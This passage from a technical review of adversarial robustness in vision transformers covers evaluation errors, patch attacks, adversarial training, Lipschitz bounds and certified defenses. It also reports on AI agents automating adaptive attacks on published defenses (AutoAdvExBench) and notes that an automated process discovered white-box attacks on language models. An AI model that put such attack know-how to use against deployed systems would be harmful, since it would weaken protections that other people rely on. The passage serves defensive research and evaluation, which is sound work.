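If an image counts as robust only when it also withstands the second team's attack, robust accuracy is 10.9 and 13.6 percent. With 100 images, the sampling error is about 6 points either way, which doesn't change the conclusion. Replacing CrossMax lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. The perturbations found after replacing it also fool the real defense, so CrossMax had been preventing the attack from finding them.

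Fort was right about the error, and right that the defense keeps more than zero accuracy. Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20 percent on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model, built on all 54 layers of its network. That is compatible with 13.6 percent for the weaker version, and both are far below the original 48 percent. The 72 percent claimed on CIFAR-10 also came from a larger model than the one the corrected attack reduced to about 11 percent, so the two figures describe different models.

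Fort also questions whether the model is wrong every time an attack succeeds. When a lecture audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's answer is arguably reasonable. The test used only two images and restricted the choice of answers, so it can't show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

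Two existing tests would have exposed the weakness in the original evaluation. The first is to plot the loss around an image. These plots showed tall, narrow spikes that became much smoother when the researchers held the randomness fixed. The second is a unit test for the attack. It retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds one. The original evaluation's attack found one only 60 percent of the time. The defense's supporters had also pointed out that attacks on it produced recognizable features of the target class, which often happens with robust models, but this case shows that it can happen with a vulnerable model too.

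To avoid repeating their error, Zhang and colleagues had the attack save its final images to disk, and a separate script loaded and tested them on the original defense. Such a script can also verify that no pixel differs from the original image by more than the budget. It needs only a few lines of code and would have caught the bug at the second round. Published evaluations of new modules need the same check, since an error can also weaken an attack, as in *Elliptical Attention*, where accuracy under the FAB attack exceeded clean accuracy.

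### When high attention fails to reveal a patch

Some defenses against adversarial patches avoid retraining by suppressing tokens that receive unusually high attention. They target these tokens because attacks such as Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool draw attention to the token under the patch. But an attacker who knows the suppression rule can design an attack against it.

*Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) describes an attack in which one region of the image causes the wrong label and a second region draws the attention, so an attention-based defense suppresses tokens other than the harmful ones. In tests on ImageNet with several ViTs and patch attacks, high attention moved away from the harmful region while the attack kept much of its effect. High attention is therefore an unreliable sign of where a patch is, and a defense that relies on it could remove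 useful parts of the image instead of the patch.

The second region assumes an attacker who can alter more than one part of the image. A defense that claims protection only against a single patch need not withstand such an attacker, but its designers should state this limit. Attacks on attention can also work without a patch. *Corrupting Attention* disrupts an object detector's encoder with small changes spread over the whole image, without directing attention to any single token. A rule that looks for one conspicuous token would probably miss this attack.

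The same question applies to any module that determines which evidence a model relies on, including Filtered-ViT and STRAP-ViT. Each needs a test in which the attacker tries to make it favor harmful evidence and discount useful evidence.

### AI agents as attackers

Most modules would never undergo a good adaptive attack if every such attack required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must produce attacked images within the budget. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. That threshold is convenient for scoring, but a defense whose accuracy falls from 80 to 39 percent may still be better than none.

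The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. To find the published ones, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 with distinct defenses and public code. After a few hours of effort on each, they could run the code from only 46. A robustness claim is hard to test if nobody else can run the model.

The researchers divided each attack into four stages. In this version, the most successful agent on published defenses was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its progress through the stages was as follows.

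| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had tested robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. When the agent did get a defense running, the usual obstacle was a step without a useful derivative. In one case the agent invented a gradient for such a step that simply added up the input pixels, and following it was useless as an attack.

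In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defenses and 79 percent of the simplified ones, and an ensemble of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to design new attacks instead of applying known ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes how an automated research process discovered white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

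These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Designers of a new module could now run an agent against their own code before publishing. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense. A successful attack would show that the defense can be broken, once a separate script had confirmed that the attack stayed within the perturbation budget. A failed attack would be informative only if the agent's log showed that it had run the model correctly, found a substitute for every blocked gradient and passed a unit test like the one above.

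## Adversarial training as the standard to beat

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbations generated against it during training, held up best of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked. On ImageNet, it gives ViTs roughly 40 to 70 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while an ordinary ViT has almost none. A new module is useful against attackers only if it improves on adversarial training, and few of the papers proposing modules made that comparison.

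### The objective and its cost

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower the loss L on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ).

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch, the program holds the weights fixed and takes K gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and takes one step on the weights to lower the loss. The next time an image comes up, the program makes a new perturbation, because the old one targeted weights that have since changed.

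Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) therefore treats 50 epochs with two steps as equal in computation to 75 epochs with one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

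Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, as a linear classifier can illustrate. Suppose an image has one strong feature with a value of 1 and 100 weak features with a value of 0.05 each, all pointing to the correct class, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.1. A model that uses only the weak features, each with a weight of 1, has a score of 5, but the attacker can lower it by 100 × 0.1 = 10 and reverse the decision. A model that uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 5, has the same score, and the attacker can lower it by only 0.5. Adversarial training favors the second model, even though the weak features would help on clean images where the strong one is missing.

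In practice, adversarial training lowers a small ViT's clean accuracy by around ten points. DeiT-small reaches 79.9 percent after ordinary training on ImageNet, while a ViT-S of the same size reaches 69.2 percent after the full adversarial recipe of Singh and colleagues, which also uses only ImageNet.

### What a ViT needs from the recipe

Methods developed on CNNs don't always work on transformers. Xu, Yu and colleagues report significant incompatibilities between ViTs and two leading methods, Generalist and DBAT. Singh and colleagues built up a training recipe for ImageNet and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

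| Training | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 61.5 | 31.8 | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| Start from a normally trained model | 66.8 | 39.1 | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 46.5 |
| 300 epochs | 69.2 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Pre-training gives the ViT its largest gain, 7.3 points. The normally trained model already classifies clean images well, which makes early adversarial training easier even though the model is not yet robust. This pre-training needs no extra data, and starting from a model pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K brought no further benefit.

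Heavy augmentation is risky at the start of adversarial training. Bai and colleagues saw ViTs collapse when they used it from the first epoch, so they increased its strength gradually. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal kept augmentation weak and gradually raised the perturbation budget instead. Singh and colleagues started from a pre-trained model and could use full augmentation immediately. The ViT gained almost nothing from full augmentation in 50 epochs, but gained a further 4.8 points when training continued to 300. The table has no row for 300 epochs with weak augmentation, so it can't show how much of that gain came from longer training alone.

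Wang and colleagues instead begin training on images reduced to 112 pixels with a single PGD step, then switch to 224 pixels and three steps for a short final stage. A ViT-B/16 had 39.3 percent accuracy under 20-step PGD before the final stage and 52.5 percent after it. Using three steps from the beginning also gave 52.5 percent, but doubled the computation in the first stage.

Details that papers rarely discuss can matter as much as these choices. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the settings of two well-known CIFAR-10 methods, which differ slightly in weight decay, the random start of PGD and how batch normalization behaves during the attack. Those differences alone can change robust accuracy by 5 percent, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily be that far below its best.

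### Results on ImageNet

The table below lists adversarially trained models tested with AutoAttack at 4/255. All results are for the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench selected. The last column names the work that lists each result, though some results come from earlier papers.

| Model | Clean | Robust | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 34.9 | *EasyRobust* |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.6 | 43.0 | *EasyRobust* |
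| Swin-B | 75.1 | 47.4 | *EasyRobust* |
| ViT-B/16, 50 epochs | 73.3 | 50.0 | Singh and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, 300 epochs | 76.6 | 53.5 | Singh and colleagues |
| Swin-B, 300 epochs | 76.2 | 56.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.2 | 56.3 | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0 | 58.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 59.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14, over a billion web images | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues |

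ViT-B/16 reaches 43.0, 50.0 or 53.5 percent robust accuracy depending on the training recipe, a range of more than ten points and several times the gain from most add-ons. At 1/255, Elliptical Attention raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points to 27.5 percent, and RPC-Attention raised it by 1.7 points to 24.7 percent. The adversarially trained ViT-S reaches 44.0 percent at 4/255, and therefore at least that much at 1/255, where the attack is weaker. It has about four times as many parameters as the models with those add-ons, which accounts for some of the difference. But size alone doesn't protect a ViT at 4/255, since much larger undefended ones fall to zero.

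The choice of test images alone can change a score by more than those gains. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3 percent for Swin-L and 60.1 percent for ConvNeXt-L on 1,000 random validation images. The table lists 59.6 and 58.5 percent for what are apparently the same trained models. The standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so these differences don't imply that either measurement is wrong.

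Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models categorize images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which a pair of robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four models used to make the images agreed with individual participants about half the time. The average had to be near 50 percent because a participant's choice could match only one model of the pair. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. A model can therefore resist small perturbations and still place class boundaries differently from people.

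### Whether more data is enough

ViT-g reached 71.0 percent with a larger model, far more images and about 12 times the computation of the previous record, so its result does not isolate the effect of data. A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer by replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, while keeping the number of samples seen during training the same. A ViT-L/16 improved from 54.7 to 56.1 percent under 20-step PGD, and its clean accuracy rose from 74.8 to 75.8 percent. Tripling the length of the first training stage as well raised accuracy under PGD to 58.3 percent. More varied images seem to help a little on their own and more when the model trains for longer.

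Without adversarial training, more data doesn't have a comparable effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so the 3.2-point drop may partly reflect model size.

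These "attacks" were colored masks, pasted objects, random changes, the ImageNet-C corruptions and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. None of them searches for a small perturbation that fools a particular model, so the results measure robustness to corruption and distribution shift. DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels on curated images, had the lowest attack success rate in that study, at 10.3 percent, and beat models trained on far larger collections. The adversarial training results above include no similar comparison of curated and uncurated data, which would be a natural next experiment.

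### Why convolutional networks led on CIFAR-10

For years the most robust models on CIFAR-10 were WideResNets, which are CNNs with many channels, while transformers and newer CNNs led on ImageNet. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) attributes the difference mainly to dataset size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has about 1.3 million. A ViT has to learn spatial relations that are built into a CNN, and it overfits when it has few images to learn from.

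They tested this by adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a ViT-B with 2-pixel patches had 77.2 percent accuracy on clean images and 56.9 percent under 40-step PGD. When 90 percent of the training images were generated, these rose to 94.4 and 73.8 percent.

The optimizer was another obstacle. The ViT reached 75.1 percent clean accuracy with SGD, the usual choice for WideResNets, and 94.4 percent with the Lion optimizer. Switching a WideResNet from SGD to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training both networks with the standard WideResNet recipe would therefore have made ViTs look unsuitable for the task.

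The largest ViT in the study reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.07 percent for the best earlier model, a WideResNet. But the ViT trained for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet for 2,000. At 2,000 epochs the same ViT reached 72.17 percent, so most of its lead came from longer training, which Wu and colleagues did not try on a WideResNet. A larger WideResNet, the one to which Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse, reaches 73.71 percent. Transformers can therefore match or slightly exceed CNNs on small images with enough data and training time, but the evidence for an advantage beyond that is weak.

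On ImageNet, whether ViTs or modern CNNs are more robust also depends on scale. When Wang and colleagues trained both on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B had higher accuracy under PGD than ViT-B, at 54.2 percent to 52.5. With 400 million additional web images and larger models, ViT-L did better than ConvNeXt-L, at 62.2 percent to 58.5. Both the data and the model size changed, so either could have reversed the order.

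### A convolutional stem, trained and tested under attack

The convolutional stem is one of the few architectural changes with good evidence from adversarially trained models. Singh and colleagues turn the image into tokens with four small convolutional layers instead of a matrix multiplication on each patch. Each layer halves the image's width and height. The output is still a 14-by-14 grid of tokens, but each token already contains information from neighboring patches. In a ViT-S, the stem increases the number of parameters from 22.1 to 22.8 million.

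The researchers trained all the models against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value, then attacked them under two limits not used in training. The ℓ₂ norm is the length of the perturbation, and its limit of 2 would let an attacker change four values from black to full brightness. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and its limit of 75 would allow 75 such changes. Both limits let an attacker make large changes to a few pixels, which the training limit prevented. The table shows how many points of accuracy the stem added.

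| Model and training | Clean | Trained limit, 4/255 | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, random start, 50 epochs | +1.3 | +2.6 | +3.7 | +5.3 |
| ViT-S, full recipe | +3.3 | +4.0 | +12.9 | +11.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, random start, 50 epochs | +0.2 | +0.5 | +11.3 | +9.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, full recipe | +0.3 | +0.9 | +10.4 | +9.6 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained start, 50 epochs | +1.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

The first and third rows are the fairest comparisons. Singh and colleagues had no pre-trained models with a stem for the full recipe, so they attached new stems to existing models and trained these for another 100 epochs on clean images. The models without a stem did not get that extra training, which may account for part of the difference in the second row. The two versions of ViT-S that started from random weights had the same training, and the one with a stem still scored 2.6 points higher. The standard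 error of such a difference is just under one point with 5,000 test images.

The convolutional stem added almost nothing to ConvNeXt's accuracy within the limit used in training but about ten points outside it, so a test at 4/255 alone would have missed nearly all of the benefit. The reverse experiment on InternImage, which already has a convolutional stem, supports this result: replacing the stem with simple patches left accuracy at 4/255 unchanged but lowered it under the other two limits. However, the stem made ViT-B slightly worse under the ℓ₁ limit, and Singh and colleagues do not explain why it helps so much in the smaller models.

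This is better evidence than an AutoAttack gain on an undefended model. The baseline is already robust, so the stem has to add something that adversarial training doesn't provide. The two versions are nearly the same size. Convolutions, normalization and a smooth activation function give an attacker usable gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The improvement also appears in two families of networks and under attacks that neither version trained against. The main weakness is that the published tables give a single figure for each model and no spread across training runs.

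### Training only the layers that overfit

During adversarial training, a model can keep improving on the perturbed training images while its accuracy on new images stalls or falls. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by changing only a few layers at a time. After a period of ordinary adversarial training, it computes the length of the loss gradient for each layer's weights. A long gradient means small changes to those weights would raise the loss sharply, which the paper treats as a sign of overfitting. To reduce that sensitivity, SAFER trains the roughly 5 percent of layers with the longest gradients using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and freezes the rest. It repeats the selection every ten epochs. The method adds about 3 percent to the training time.

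The table shows results for a DeiT-tiny on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with SGD | 75.5 | 48.1 | 43.6 |
| SAM on all layers | 77.1 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| SAM on randomly chosen layers | 79.2 | 65.5 | 45.4 |
| SAFER | 82.4 | 68.5 | 50.1 |

SAFER gains 20.4 points under PGD but only 6.5 under AutoAttack. Selecting the layers at random, which serves as a control, gains 17 points under PGD and less than 2 under AutoAttack. Training a few layers at a time therefore seems to make PGD less effective without making the model much more robust. Gopal and colleagues rule out gradient masking because attacks transferred from other models did less damage than direct ones. This is true when both attacks are of the same type. But perturbations that AutoAttack made on a DeiT-small reduced the SAFER model's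 accuracy to 52.3 percent, compared with 68.5 percent under direct PGD, so the PGD figures for this model are evidently too high.

Under AutoAttack, SAFER still beats random selection by 4.7 points, so choosing the right layers appears to help. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy, which makes a lucky result unlikely. They tested only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. *S2O* (2026), which bases its training method on statistics of the model's weights, also reports AutoAttack gains on Imagenette of 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S. Neither method changes the architecture, and their gains are as large as those of many new modules.

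### Where the robustness sits

If adversarial training changes some parts of a ViT more than others, a module's position may affect how much it helps. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for those parts in CLIP by replacing the components of an ordinary image encoder, starting from the input, with those of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version. Accuracy was measured under AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 55.0 percent. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7 percent, and the remaining layers contributed little.

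The robust patch layer amplifies low frequencies and weakens high ones. The first attention block responds less to image content. The cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. When Nie and colleagues also replaced deeper layers, both clean and robust accuracy fell on a set of flower photographs not used in FARE's training. They always replaced layers starting from the front, so the experiment doesn't measure how much robustness the deeper layers would provide without the early ones.

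They then imitated the two early changes in an add-on called R-Adapt, which blurs the input slightly and inserts a fixed pattern into the first block, with all the original weights frozen. Averaged over 16 datasets, they report 10.8 percent higher clean accuracy and 4.4 percent higher robust accuracy than FARE, an adversarially trained model. Other add-ons lack this kind of comparison. The blur is an ordinary differentiable filter, so a white-box attack can compute gradients through it and concentrate the perturbation in the low frequencies that survive.

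*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers one theoretical reason why attention might respond less to the image after adversarial training. It analyzes a simplified two-layer transformer whose input has one informative patch among noisy ones. With a small perturbation budget, attention learns to favor the informative patch. With a moderate budget, the perturbations cancel the updates to the attention weights, which stay nearly uniform, and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still classify robustly if the signal is strong enough. A real ViT is far more complicated, but the result suggests that a module that sharpens or reweights attention may have much less variation in attention to act on in an adversarially trained model than in a normally trained one.

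*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2021 paper that introduced RVT, suggests from an analysis of gradients that the residual path is another weak point. This path carries each token's earlier content past the attention and feed-forward stages, and it appears to give attackers much of the information they use. The paper also finds that early layers in adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations across the whole image than on local ones, and warns that CNN-style additions may not suit them. In response, it proposes a two-stage form of adversarial training and reports better robustness and generalization across several ViT variants. The gains from the convolutional stem show that the warning about CNN-style additions can't apply to every convolution, perhaps because a stem acts before the first attention layer and leaves the later global relations undisturbed.

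### Testing an add-on under adversarial training

To test whether a module adds robustness, a researcher can train two models with the same adversarial recipe, one with the module and one without. The recipe should first bring the plain ViT close to the published results for its size, because almost any change can improve a weak baseline. In addition to the settings that a matched baseline normally shares, the two models need the same perturbation budget and number of PGD steps in training. They should also be tested at the same image size. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, testing at 288 pixels instead of 224 raised the score of the ViT-S with a convolutional stem from 48.1 to 49.3 percent, with no further training.

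The attack used in training has to work on the added module. If the module contains a hard selection or a rounding step, ordinary PGD will produce weak perturbations, and the model will learn to resist only those. This is how thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained model less robust. A substitute gradient, like those used in adaptive attacks, can solve the problem in both training and testing. The final evaluation still needs an adaptive attack, since MeanSparse improved adversarially trained models under AutoAttack but not under BPDA.

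The last step is to test both models on threats neither was trained on, such as ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks, adversarial patches, corruptions and images from other sources. If the module helps at 4/255 but does worse on the rest, it has probably specialized the model to the training attack. If it helps only on the rest, as the stem does in ConvNeXt, it may still be worth having. A 50-epoch run with a ViT-S is enough for a first answer and short enough to repeat with several random seeds before training a larger model.

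## Bounds and certificates: what can be proved about an attention model

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, even for an adversarially trained model. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certificate, is therefore a lower limit. Self-attention makes certificates difficult to obtain for ViTs, and the methods that work best mostly avoid analyzing it.

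### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. It limits how much F can amplify a change. Suppose F turns an image into class scores, and ‖·‖ is ordinary (ℓ₂) length. If the image moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the gap between the top two scores is to lower one and raise the other equally, which narrows it by at most √2 · Lr. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

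r = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

If the top two class scores are 4.0 and 2.6 and the model's Lipschitz constant L is 2, the certified radius is 1.4/(2√2) ≈ 0.495, slightly below the ℓ₂ attack limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

A large gap between scores is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two CNNs on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to close it, so the network's L must be at least 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

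### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case, each of the N tokens is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. The output for token i is then the average of all tokens xⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ).

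At xᵢ = 0 all the scores are zero, so every weight is 1/N. Raising xᵢ by a small amount δ raises the score of token j by δxⱼ, which changes its weight by δ(xⱼ − x̄)/N, where x̄ is the mean. Summing these changes times xⱼ gives δ times the variance of the tokens. Token i is also one of the values in the average, which adds δ/N. The rate of change is therefore

1/N + variance of the tokens,

and the variance has no upper limit.

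The rate is 1 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1, and about 6,667 for the tokens 0, 100 and −100. In the second case, moving the first token from −0.05 to 0.05 changes its output from −99 to 99, because its attention switches from one distant token to the other.

### What holds for bounded inputs

A ViT normalizes its tokens before each attention stage, so attention never receives arbitrarily large ones. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if no token is longer than R, the constant of one attention head is at most

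√3 ‖V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n ).

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix that produces the values, A combines the query and key matrices with the usual scaling, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. The bound grows with the square root of n, so reducing the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels, which raises the number of tokens from 197 to 785, doubles the bound.

This growth can occur when all n tokens attend to the same one. Moving that token by δ can then move every output by δ, and the combined change has length √n · δ. Attention-Fool is designed to draw all queries to one key, which creates the same situation. Castin and colleagues measured slower growth, close to n^(1/4), when they fed ordinary text to the language model BERT, but growth reached √n on inputs they constructed to produce it.

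The bound can also be very large. Measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that ‖A‖R² is at least on the order of 100 in BERT and GPT-2. For ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 197 tokens, the bound is about 4,900. Since a ViT has a fixed number of tokens, a designer could divide the attention output by the bound to guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but attention would then contribute almost nothing compared with the residual connection.

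Some modified attention layers have a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and compute both with the same matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so distant tokens get exponentially small weights and can't produce a huge variance. The bound still grows with the number of tokens n, slightly faster than √n. If queries and keys use separate matrices, this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, just like dot-product attention.

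LipsFormer, another design Brau and colleagues describe, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces standard layer normalization, which can amplify a change enormously when a token's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider these layers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

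### Why a bound on one layer says little about the model

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. ViT-Base has 24 stages, each of which adds its output to its input. If each stage's own constant were 1, the constant after the addition could be 2, and the bound for the network would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A score gap of 5 would then certify a radius of 0.0000002. The step from one pixel value to the next, 1/255, is nearly 20,000 times larger.

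Halving one stage's constant would double this radius, but it would still be too small to be useful. Proposition 1 of *Elliptical Attention* has the same limitation because it bounds only a single layer.

The product can also greatly overstate the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

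The most successful Lipschitz certificates come from networks whose layers all have a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network with two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They left out attention because its constant is hard to control, and instead exchanged information between positions by shifting some channels one step sideways, up or down. The network's matrices are orthogonal, so they never change a vector's length.

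On ImageNet, one version has 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0 percent clean and 22.4 percent certified accuracy. Certifying an image takes only one forward pass, but both versions have much lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ViT-B, which reaches about 80 percent with far fewer parameters.

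### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a ViT, because it doesn't use the network's own Lipschitz constant. It certifies a new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Choose a noise level σ and add Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to a first batch of copies. The most common label becomes the prediction.
2. Classify a second, larger batch and count how many copies get this label.
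3. From the count, compute p, a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The limit should hold with high confidence, such as 99.9 percent.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the ℓ₂ radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the same label. The lower limit is then about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, and the certified radius is 0.61.

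The formula is another Lipschitz certificate. Let p(x) be the exact probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. This function is zero when p(x) is 0.5, so an attacker must move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to lower p(x) to 0.5.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the noise level σ for each image. The proof requires σ to stay constant near the image, so the method smooths the second model too and uses the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative gains in certified accuracy of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the second model adds about 60 percent to the computation needed for a prediction.

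Certification takes a lot of computation even without the second model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies to find each radius and tested only 250 ImageNet images, so its results have a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way. If all 10,000 votes agree, the radius in the example is 1.6, and 100,000 unanimous votes would raise it only to 1.9. The certificate also has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at the confidence level used here.

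Smoothing could help test an added module. The proof relies on vote counts instead of gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result, even if the module uses hard token selection. A researcher could smooth a ViT with and without the module and compare certified accuracy. The certificates would apply only to the smoothed models, and higher certified accuracy would mainly reflect better accuracy under Gaussian noise.

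### Adding the noise inside a ViT

A related method, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network and bases its proof of robustness on differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input. The proof requires a limit on how much a change in the pixels can change the values to which the noise is added. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the noise right after the linear layer that turns patches into tokens, where such a limit is easy to enforce.

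When noise was instead added after the first attention block, accuracy on a dataset of house numbers stayed at its noise-free level, however strong the noise. This does not certify robustness, because there is no limit on how far an attacker can move the attention output. The network may have kept its accuracy by learning to make its activations much larger than the noise.

The choice of limit matters even after the patch layer. A version with Laplace noise, using a limit inherited from work on CNNs, fell to chance accuracy because the limit shrank the tokens until the signal was about 4 percent as large as the noise. Constraining the layer's largest singular value instead left the signal 2.4 times as large as the noise, and training worked again. Yan and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised certified accuracy on three small-image datasets, compared with models trained on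 the same budget without attacks.

### Certified defense against patches

Attention clearly helps certify robustness to adversarial patches. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced Smoothed-ViT, the voting defense to which Filtered-ViT added a filter. Smoothed-ViT classifies 224 copies of an image, each showing only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide at a different position, and counts each classification as one vote.

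A square patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + 19 − 1 of the strips. At worst, it moves Δ votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2Δ. A 32-pixel patch, which covers 2 percent of the image, touches at most 50 strips. A prediction that wins by 150 votes to 40 is therefore certified, because the attacker can only make it 100 to 90, but one that wins by 150 to 55 is not, because the attacker could make it 100 to 105.

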